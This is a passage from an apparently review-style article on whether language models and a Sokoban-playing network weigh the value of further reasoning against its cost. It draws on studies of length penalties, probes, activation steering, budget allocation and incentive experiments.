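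where $\pi(y\mid z_k,x)$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ to question $x$ after the chain, and $l(z_k)$ is the chain's length. The full reward also contains the probability of the right answer without any reasoning, but that term is the same for all four chains and cancels. The selection step therefore never compares reasoning with answering at once. It only favours chains that do better for their length than the other chains for the same question. A chain that is ten tokens shorter can beat one that makes the right answer up to 2.7 times as probable.

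The method's token savings over STaR, a similar training method based only on whether the answer is right, extended to MMLU-CF, a test not used in training. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 36 percent fewer tokens than with STaR, and the one with 8 billion wrote 28 percent fewer. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher for the smaller model and 3.8 points lower for the larger one, and the two methods' 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

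De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models wrote less on easy questions, defined as those the base model answered correctly without reasoning. The table shows average tokens per question.

| Method | 3B model: hard | 3B model: easy | Reduction | 8B model: hard | 8B model: easy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 210 | 170 | 19% | 198 | 151 | 24% |
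| STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| Rational Metareasoning | 145 | 72 | 50% | 139 | 89 | 36% |

On the larger model, STaR shortened the reasoning on easy questions by the same proportion as Rational Metareasoning, although STaR's reward has no penalty for length. Writing less on easy questions therefore doesn't show that a model weighs the benefit of more reasoning against the computation it takes. A model that imitates successful chains of reasoning will also write less on easy questions if they take fewer steps to solve.

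The type of question could also produce the effect. The base models did poorly without reasoning on arithmetic and logic, so the easy set probably contains more questions about science and common sense. A model that had learned to write briefly about common sense would seem to be adjusting to difficulty. On the smaller model, the penalty widened the gap between easy and hard questions, but a stronger tendency to vary length by question type could explain that too. The penalty was 0.1 throughout training and never appeared in the input, so these results can't show whether the model would respond to a different penalty.

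### New budgets and new workloads

The online version of Damani and colleagues' system can adapt to a new budget immediately by using the same predictions and allocating more or fewer samples. The table needs new entries for each budget, and it can exceed the budget if the mix of questions changes. A change in the acceptable risk can also change which simple policy is better. When Dong and colleagues raised the permitted share of lost questions from 5 to 20 percent, the better policy changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations.

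They also tested each policy under a changed workload by setting it on one task and using it unchanged on another. The token limit and the learned rule each lost more than the permitted 5 percent in 18 of 44 such transfers. When Qwen3-8B moved from school to competition mathematics, the token limit lost 22.6 percent of the questions and the learned rule lost 21.6 percent. Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning. When it needed shorter reasoning, both policies usually stayed within the permitted loss but saved far fewer tokens than they could have.

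The learned rule uses features of each question's reasoning, but it gave no more protection than a constant token limit. A predictor of gains may have the same weakness because it also learns from a particular set of questions. Damani and colleagues did not test their predictor on a new kind of task.

A threshold can still work well on new questions. Ding and colleagues applied their gate without changes to 231 questions from JevBench, an independent test of short decisions. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned on 29 percent of them and answered 97.0 percent correctly, compared with 97.8 percent when it always reasoned. The model was already right on 89.6 percent without reasoning, so there were few errors for reasoning to correct.

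A transferred policy that fails is fairly easy to reset. Dong and colleagues used labelled questions from the new task to choose a new token limit or stopping threshold, and average losses fell below 5 percent in all 44 transfers without changing the classifier. With a 5 percent risk limit, the procedure needs at least 59 labelled questions. It balances savings against lost answers only once, during calibration, and the model then reasons under a fixed rule until someone repeats the procedure.

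## What do networks represent when they think for longer?

Most of the controllers in these comparisons are rules or modules that researchers attached to a language model. A reasoning model also varies how long it reasons without an attached controller. It stops when it writes a marker that separates the reasoning from the answer, and it tends to write that marker later on harder problems. Researchers have searched the activations of such models for what determines when they write the marker. They have done similar work, in much more detail, on a small network that plays a puzzle game.

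### Predicting length from the question

The length of a model's reasoning is largely predictable before the reasoning begins. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B and four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. For each question, drawn from the MATH collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, they recorded the model's activations just before reasoning began. They fitted a linear probe to predict reasoning length from these activations, using nine-tenths of the questions, and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual length rose through the layers and reached about 0.84.

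They then averaged the activations for each level of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The vectors grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tokens the model wrote.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. The probe alone doesn't establish that, since a network may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. The activations are also the same for every attempt at a question, so this probe can tell questions apart but can't detect that one attempt is going better than another.

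### Lengthening and shortening the reasoning

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Sheng and colleagues added a multiple of the average vector $r$ to the activations $h$ at every layer and position:

$$h' = h+\lambda r$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the activations resemble those for a harder question, and a negative $\lambda$ makes them resemble those for an easier one. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The vector came from mathematics problems, so this benchmark also tests how far its effect generalizes.

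| Model | $\lambda=-0.2$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 7,876 tokens, 40.2% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,927 tokens, 51.6% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 6,810 tokens, 59.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
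| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 8,763 tokens, 60.2% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every model. Adding it lengthened the reasoning in three of the four, but shortened it in the 14-billion-parameter model. With the strongest subtraction, the three distilled models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the subtraction probably damaged their ability to answer as well as shortening their reasoning.

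A moderate addition raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The largest gain on a single test, 5.8 points, was on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Subtraction saved many tokens without reducing accuracy on the easiest MATH problems and on a sample of 100 MMLU questions. Without either change, then, these models write much more than they need to on easy questions and sometimes slightly too little on hard ones.

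The vector affects the length of the reasoning partly by changing the logit of the marker that ends it. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Subtracting the vector raised the marker's logit and adding it lowered the logit, by much more than it changed the logits of random tokens. The length of the final answer hardly changed.

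The researchers also tried to get the same result by multiplying the marker's logit by a constant. With a factor of 0.8, the models wrote thousands of extra tokens and got almost nothing right. With a factor of 2, four of the five models behaved almost as before. The 7-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning to about 1,000 tokens, but its answers grew to nearly 5,800 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92 to 56 percent. Sheng and colleagues infer that the marker's logit results from the planning rather than causing it. Multiplication is a crude test of this, though, because it changes the largest logits most. Adding a constant would be closer to what the vector does.

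### A difficulty direction in many models

Language models other than reasoning models also carry a readable difficulty signal. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models, with 500 questions from each set of problems. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difficulty ratings on competition mathematics, where the ratings came from people's success rates, and 0.81 on programming contests, also rated from human results. The correlation was 0.58 on school mathematics, where the ratings came from language models' success rates. Larger models gave better probes, most clearly on the two sets rated from human results.

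This matters for budgeting because the value of further computation depends on the model's own chances of solving a problem, but the activations seem to hold more information about how hard people find it. The comparison is confounded because the sets contain different problems as well as different ratings.

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along its difficulty direction. Pushing it towards "easy" shortened its output, as in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, but raised its accuracy on mathematics problems. Pushing it towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy. This is probably because shorter output leaves less room for repetition, and this small model often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. In one example, it wrote the same meaningless word over and over.

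Sheng and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest model. On a test of predicting program output, subtracting the vector cut the model's reasoning from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens and raised its accuracy from 8.7 to 26.3 percent. Its long responses tended to lose track of the instructions or reach the length limit. So the direction usually changes the length of reasoning in the same way whether or not the extra tokens help.

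### Difficulty or expected gain?

A difficulty signal that feeds into the marker's logit would be a learned cue. Explicit metareasoning would require the model to compare an estimate of expected gain with a separate estimate of the computation needed. Steering alone doesn't show which one a model uses. Raising the vector artificially would produce long and useless reasoning even if the vector were an estimate of expected gain, because the estimate would then be false.

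The useful evidence comes from what the signal tracks when nobody interferes with it. On MATH, harder problems usually need more tokens, so difficulty and the expected gain from more reasoning rise together, and the data can't separate them. Sheng and colleagues came closer to separating them in another experiment, where they altered 100 everyday requests with a known attack that makes reasoning models write much more without changing their accuracy. The length probe predicted significantly longer reasoning on the altered requests, so the signal rose where more reasoning brought no benefit. This fits a cue better than an accurate estimate of the gain, although the attack might also have distorted a genuine estimate.

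The gain from computation can differ greatly between models on similar problems. Bulot (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models repeated fresh attempts at MATH problems with limits between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, excluding problems that a model could solve almost at once. As the limit increased, the share of problems that Ministral-3 usually solved rose from 0 to 79 percent, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10 and 12 percent. A budget rule based on human-rated difficulty would give both models the same budget for a given problem, even though extra tokens helped Ministral-3 far more.

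Failed attempts also give some reason to doubt that expected gain controls length. On the visual puzzles that Wang analysed, the models' failed chains of reasoning were typically a little over twice as long as their successful ones, and the pattern was similar on a test of intuitive reasoning. Among chains of equal length, failed ones contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" on the visual puzzles and more repetition on the relational task. A model that estimated its chances of success accurately would stop more of these attempts early. But a long failure isn't always a mistake, since an attempt can look promising for a long time and still fail.

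Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and Russell looked for a representation of what tokens cost. Their results are evidence for a signal that varies with difficulty and influences output length, but not for either of the two quantities that explicit metareasoning would compare.

### When a probe reads the problem instead of the attempt

Other probes aim to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attempt will succeed. They often score well, and some developers use these predictions to stop reasoning early. Bulut argues that many of the scores mainly reflect which problems are easy.

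The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and succeeds nine times, then makes ten at a hard problem and succeeds once. A probe that only detects which problem the model is working on gives every easy attempt the same high score and every hard attempt the same low score. Of the 100 ways to pair a success with a failure, the probe ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it detects nothing about how any attempt is going.

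In general, if $w$ is the fraction of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=w\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A probe that reads only the problem always scores 0.5 within problems. If researchers collect one attempt per problem, $w$ is zero, and the overall score can't show whether the probe has detected anything about the attempt.

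Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using a public collection of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. He predicted whether each attempt was right from the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This method uses neither the question nor the reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.873. Published AUROCs for probes of internal states range from 0.79 to 0.95.

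Bulut then reconstructed one of those probes, which reads the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after four tokens of its response. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.849. The data contained 256 attempts at each problem, so he could also compare attempts at the same problem. On the 22 problems with enough of both outcomes, the AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than guessing. It stayed near chance at all ten token positions he tested, up to the 512th.

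The overall score also fell quickly, to 0.586 by the 16th token, which Bulut could no longer distinguish from chance. The information about difficulty in the latest hidden states seems to come from the question and fade as the model writes. The question could still have a lasting influence, because the model can look back at it. But a probe reading the newest tokens may find little information about difficulty by the time the model could reasonably stop.

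In another test, Bulut fixed the whole procedure before looking at the results. A baseline predicted success from the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, simple text features and which model was used. He then added fifteen measures of the model's internal dynamics over the first 512 tokens, such as its uncertainty about each next token and the movement of its hidden state. On held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the improvement was not statistically detectable. With only 17 test problems and two small models, a moderate benefit remains possible.

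The hidden states do contain some information about individual attempts. When Bulut retrained the hidden-state probe to compare attempts at the same problem, its average AUROC was 0.556 at the 32nd token. Most of the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. On two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

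These experiments concern eventual success, which Zhou and colleagues showed differs from the gain from continuing. A probe for expected gain would therefore need Bulut's controls for the problem and also a control for the quality of the current answer.

### Probing for expected gain

No published experiment appears to have found a reasoning model's own estimate of expected gain and shown that the model uses it to decide when to stop. The closest work is on latent reasoners, small language models that carry out intermediate steps as internal states instead of writing them down. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, trained a predictor of how much better a model's answer could still become. Let $B_t$ be the highest chance of a right answer that the model has reached by step $t$. If the model normally runs $K$ steps, the target after step $t$ is

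$$B_K-B_t$$

For example, suppose the chances after each of six steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. After the third step, the best chance so far is 0.6 and the best overall is 0.8, so the remaining gain is 0.2. After the fourth step, the remaining gain is zero, and the last two steps only lower the chance.

Such harm is common in these models. Chen and colleagues tracked the probabilities of candidate answers across the steps. Early steps kept introducing new candidates, while later steps mostly shifted probability among existing ones. These later shifts overturned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

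The predictor uses recent changes in the model's hidden state and output probabilities, and a separate rule converts its estimate into a number of further steps. On three sets of arithmetic problems, this method was more accurate in every setting than running all the steps, and it saved up to 29 percent of them. The largest improvement in accuracy was from 71.7 to 78.9 percent, for a model based on GPT-2.

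A latent reasoner's internal trajectory contains usable information about the results of further steps. The model cannot be using that information to decide when to stop, because without the added predictor it always runs the same number of steps. The predictor's target also leaves out the computation those steps require. Like the halting heads that learn from measured benefit, this predictor shows what a designer can extract from a network, but not what the network itself compares.

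### A network that walks in circles

The best-studied network that gives itself more time is much smaller and plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network, which has 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels. Before each move, it runs its three recurrent layers three times. It gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every move.

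The network has no halting gate, and its original version could not stand still. But it sometimes walks in a small circle back to where it began, without touching a box. This lowers its score and leaves the puzzle as it was, so only the network's internal state can have changed.

To see what changes, the researchers trained a probe that predicts, for every square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together these predictions form a plan. The plan's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false predictions, was 86 percent, and the probe predicted pushes 50 moves ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. The plan influences behaviour. When the researchers altered the activations to change a box's predicted direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49 percent of cases. In 82 percent of cases, the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions.

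The table compares steps inside circles with steps taken at the same point in other episodes, on hard levels.

| | In a circle | Not in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51% | 68% |
| Improvement in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it circles. This may be partly because a poor plan has more room for improvement. The interventions are stronger evidence. Most circles begin within the first five moves of a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network process the opening position six times before moving, about 75 percent of these early circles disappeared. In another test, when the agent was about to circle, they gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it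 then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves.

They also retrained the network with an extra action, waiting, which carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points in different versions, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often the network waited instead of walking in circles. The total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the share of levels solved fell from about 70 to 60 percent. If the network walked in circles only by mistake, a smaller penalty for waiting would give it no reason to wait instead.

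### How much does waiting really cost?

At first sight the constant total is puzzling. If thinking time becomes cheaper, a network that weighs cost against benefit should buy more of it. But the 0.1-point penalty is only part of the price. Training discounted later rewards by 3 percent per step, so waiting also makes every future reward worth less. If $p$ is the penalty for waiting and $V$ is the expected discounted score from the current position, one step of delay costs

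$$p+0.03\,V$$

For a level that takes 30 moves, with the boxes reaching their targets at even intervals, $V$ is about 4.5. Each wait then loses the network roughly 0.24 points in all when the penalty is 0.1 and 0.19 when it is 0.05, so halving the penalty reduces the loss by only about a fifth. A nearly constant total amount of thinking is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores this loss.

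The experiment can't show that the network computes the penalty for waiting either. Each version trained with its own fixed penalty, so training could have set the right amount of waiting for each one. A better test would change the penalty after training and give the network some input that indicates the change.

### The planning circuit

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another agent with the same design. They decoded the routes it planned to walk and the routes along which it planned to push boxes. To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered its activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the longer walking route in 90 to 99 percent of cases and the longer pushing route in 56 to 81 percent. Random alterations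 of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of cases.

When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it fifteen extra passes through its layers, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. In some examples, the agent dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one, which looked like evaluation, but they identified these examples by inspection and did not measure the values of the competing routes.

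In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the mechanism behind such plans. They found that particular channels of the network's hidden state each represent a direction of movement. Strong activation at a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in that direction. In one step of computation, the network's weights extend a path from square to square. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, so that an alternative can develop. When two directions compete at a square, each inhibits the other and the stronger one wins.

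The researchers tested these claims by intervening on the network. Repeatedly erasing the stored contents of 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11 percent. When they removed the connections through which two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

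### Does the network compare values?

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for search in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no representation of the values of competing plans. They also found only a weak relation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. Failing to find a representation doesn't prove that it is absent, and the network could be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

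The network does have an output trained to predict a value, separate from the output that selects moves. It predicts the total future reward from the current state, and the training method uses this prediction to judge how well moves turned out. A probe could recover the prediction from the hidden state, explaining at least 98 percent of its variation. But the output that selects moves doesn't take the prediction as an input. The prediction is also a single number for the whole state, whereas comparing waiting with acting requires a value for each.

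The later account complicates the negative result about plans. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken the activations in the path channels to values of moves, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the stronger path wins. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The likeness is imperfect because the activations don't fall as a path gets longer, although every move carries a penalty of 0.1 points. The network generally takes short routes only because a short path connects the box to the target sooner and so wins before longer paths can.

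The researchers found that the network compares routes for a box. This comparison determines what to do, not whether to think for longer, and it leaves out the penalty for taking steps, which a decision about thinking time would need. The network doesn't even seem to represent that it is circling. A probe for circling reached an F1 score of 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always answering yes.

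A simpler mechanism might produce the circles. If no path yet connects the boxes to the targets strongly enough, the agent may have no clear push to make and drift until one forms. That would be an amortized rule with plan strength as the cue. It would also explain why the agent circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable, since no complete plan can then form. But every move carries the same penalty in the original game, so circling loses nothing on an unsolvable level, and a network that compared values might do it too. One could test the idea by strengthening the path channels just as a circle begins, without making the plan more accurate. If plan strength is the cue, the agent should stop circling and start pushing boxes too soon.

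## Do reasoning models respond to stakes, prices and scarcity?

Probes have not settled whether reasoning models estimate the value of further thought, but the models' behaviour offers more evidence. Researchers have tested how these models respond to changes in stakes and prices, and to a budget shared across several questions. The most thorough test concerns the shared budget.

### One budget for a whole exam

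In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. Each model received every question and its point value at the start, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them. When the reasoning ended, a second prompt collected the answers, which did not count against the budget. The researchers built 50 exams of each length and reused them while changing the order of the questions, their points or the instructions.

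To measure effort, the researchers split the reasoning at each mention of a question's label and counted the tokens up to the next label. They then correlated the tokens spent on a question with its position in the exam, its difficulty and its points. Hard questions can happen to fall early or late in a sample of exams, so they used partial rank correlations for position and difficulty:

$$\rho_{t,\pi\mid d}=\frac{\rho_{t,\pi}-\rho_{t,d}\,\rho_{\pi,d}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{t,d}^2)(1-\rho_{\pi,d}^2)}}$$

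Here $t$ is the number of tokens, $\pi$ the position and $d$ the difficulty. The formula removes the part of the correlation between tokens and position that difficulty could explain. The exams used to test the effect of points gave each question a random value from 1 to 15 points, so ordinary rank correlations were enough. The table shows averages over all seven models.

| Rank correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
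|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order and position | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Solving order and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and they put less and less effort into later questions as the exams got longer. In 20-question exams, the open models made a substantial attempt at 40 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash at only 23 percent. The number of points a question was worth had little effect on how much effort it received.

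Fan and colleagues call the response to difficulty reactive. They argue that if a model decided in advance which questions deserved more tokens, the correlation between tokens and difficulty would hold steady or strengthen as tokens became scarce. Instead it fades, as it would if the model kept going whenever it got into a hard question and still had tokens left. The fading alone is weak evidence. In the longest exams, more than half of the questions get no tokens, which weakens any correlation with difficulty. A good planner would also skip the hardest questions when tokens are scarce, so its correlation should fall too, or even turn negative. The order in which the model works on the questions is stronger evidence. When all questions carry the same points, a good planner starts with the easy ones, but difficulty had almost no influence on the order in short exams (−0.03) and only a little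 in the longest (+0.18).

### Did the tokens go to the right questions?

Reaching few questions isn't a mistake if the budget covers only a few. The exam is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. A simple method that usually works well is to start with the items that have the most value per unit of size. A question worth 15 points that takes 3,000 tokens yields 5 points per thousand tokens, and one worth 4 points that takes 500 tokens yields 8, so the second should come first.

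To measure how many tokens each model needed per question, Fan and colleagues had it solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They calculated each question's yield by dividing its points by the tokens the model used, and set the yield to zero if the answer was wrong. If a model had made substantial attempts at, for example, six questions in an exam, they compared those six with the six highest-yield questions and with the first six on the page.

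In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, 59 percent of the questions attempted were among those with the highest yield, the same share as random choice would give. By comparison, 76 percent were among the earliest questions. About 32 percent of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large separate budget. The share ranged from 18 percent for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51 percent for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model.

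When all questions were worth the same and came in random order, the overlap with the best questions was 47 percent, slightly below the 53 percent expected by chance. A model could produce this pattern without preferring bad questions if it worked down the list until its tokens ran out, because it would tend to run out on a question that needs many tokens.

Fan and colleagues also had the models solve each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the budget. With five questions, the models did 2.6 percentage points better with the shared budget than with equal shares. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse with the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another, so not all of that loss comes from poor allocation.

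### Planning prompts and changed points

The researchers then told the models that questions differ in difficulty and in the tokens they require, and that they should plan their token use wisely. This raised the share of questions that the open models attempted by 9, 12 and 14 percentage points as the exams grew longer. The models still chose questions much as before. In the longest exams, the correlation between the order in which models solved questions and the questions' positions in the exam fell from 0.64 to 0.60 in the open models and rose from 0.68 to 0.83 in DeepSeek-V4 Pro. In the open models, the small correlation between the tokens used on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The prompt led the models to spread their tokens more evenly, but not to choose better questions.

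In the harshest version of the test, the hardest questions come first and are worth the fewest points, so a good planner would start at the end. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the order given and scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

The open models did better here than the overall averages suggest. With the hardest questions first, all five followed the printed order less closely when easy questions carried extra points than when all questions counted equally. The correlation with the printed order dropped from 0.90 to 0.34 in the larger DeepSeek-R1 model, and from 0.26 to −0.25 in the largest Qwen model, which therefore tended to work backwards. So points influence some models when they give a strong and simple reason to reorder. A learned habit could explain this, since advice to start with the easy marks is common in writing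 about exams.

The main pattern also appeared when four models had to predict what short computer programs return. The models solved the programs almost exactly in the printed order (0.99), and token use had almost no correlation with points (0.02).

### How much does this failure show?

A model's failure to respond to points is stronger evidence against explicit metareasoning than its poor choice of questions. To choose the questions that yield the most points for the computation they take, a model must estimate that computation, and bad estimates would lead to poor choices even if it compared values correctly. It doesn't need that estimate to give a question higher priority when its points rise from 1 to 15, because the prompt states the points.

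These results are evidence against a general ability to compare the values of computations, at least in the models that Fan and colleagues tested, but they don't rule out a narrower one. Developers have seldom trained reasoning models on several questions with a shared budget, so training has rarely rewarded a model for leaving one question to spend tokens on another. A model could therefore be able to compare stopping with continuing on the current question, but unable to compare that question with the next. In the ticket example, the model can decide by comparing 0.75 for continuing with 0.60 for stopping, because the price of a thousand tokens is known. In an exam no price is given, so the model has to work out what the same tokens would earn on another question.

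Designers can leave this calculation to a separate program. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes an allocator called CLEAR, which gives no tokens to questions whose expected benefit is too small to justify the tokens they would use, and moves those tokens to more promising questions. It improved the trade-off between token use and accuracy, most of all when tokens were scarce.

### Committing to a plan in advance

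In an exam, a model has to plan while it solves. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, separated the two. They first had each model solve every problem once and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens it used. Then they showed the model a pool of about 30 problems and a budget, usually half of what it had used on the whole pool. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. The researchers scored this plan against the recorded attempts, without running the model again:

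$$\eta=\frac{V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

$V_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of problems solved under the plan, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average number solved in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the most that could be solved with perfect knowledge of the records. If random order yields 6 solved problems and perfect knowledge yields 10, an efficiency of 0.10 means 6.4 problems solved under the plan.

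Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. When the token allocations were only advisory and each problem used its recorded number of tokens, average efficiency was 0.10, barely better than a random order. When the allocations were binding, so that a problem failed if its allocation was smaller than its recorded number, average efficiency fell to −0.60. Extended reasoning made the models more accurate but didn't consistently improve their plans.

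Much of the failure came from misjudging how much computation each problem would need. Dividing the same total budget equally among the same problems, in the same order, closed 57 percent of the gap between the two scores. Binding plans also failed on pools containing only problems the model had already solved, where 66 of 71 plans had negative efficiency.

The score of −0.60 is a harsh measure because the planning prompt asked for an estimate of the tokens each problem needs without warning that a slight underestimate would forfeit the problem, so a model had little reason to add a safety margin. The random order in the formula was also not subject to binding allocations. The advisory score of 0.10 is fairer but still poor. However, every problem was worth one point, so *TRIAGE* tests whether models can predict their own success and token use, not whether they respond to stakes.

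### Questions with no answer

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also mixed unanswerable questions into pools of graduate-level science questions and measured what share of the unanswerable ones the models left out of their plans. Across the ten models they ran in both modes, this share rose from 26 percent without extended reasoning to 47 percent with it. All ten became better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, even after accounting for the answerable questions they dropped. In a smaller test of four models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B assigned tokens to nearly every question even when none had an answer.

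Al Nazi and Roy Dipta report a contrasting result from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which models fine-tuned for reasoning declined to answer about 24 percent less often. The two results concern different decisions. AbstentionBench presents one question at a time and records whether the model answers. In *TRIAGE*, the model makes a plan before attempting any question, and extended reasoning gives it time to inspect the pool. A model may notice a missing premise when sorting questions but still produce an answer when it has to respond to one.

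A model that skips unanswerable questions could be using explicit metareasoning or a learned habit of spotting missing information. Continuing to work on them is more informative, because it shows that whatever controls the model's effort doesn't track the benefit of that effort. Fan and colleagues' models spent tokens on questions beyond their ability, but this is weaker evidence of the same kind, because a model may not be able to tell at the start that it will fail.

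Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the answer is uncertain. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), telling models to reason longer lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on questions with real uncertainty about the answer, but made no difference on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, inconclusive in two frontier models, and reversed in a small model, Phi-3.5. Because the models were told to reason longer, the experiment measures the value of extra reasoning, not the models' own judgement of that value.

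### Raising the stakes

Experimental economists pay people for correct answers to see whether they try harder. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) made the same offer to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did eight tasks, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles, 20 times each. They got 68.6 percent right when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1 percent when told there was no payment.

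Reasoning models can adjust their effort by writing more or fewer tokens before they answer. This contradicts Belotti and colleagues' conclusion that language models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computational process. Their experiment also left little room for adjustment, because it set reasoning effort to "high" where a model had such a setting and limited the whole output to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy on some tasks was already close to perfect. The researchers report accuracy but not the length of reasoning by condition, so the models might have reasoned for longer without becoming more accurate. A model also has no use for fifty cents, so even one that compared values could reasonably ignore the offer.

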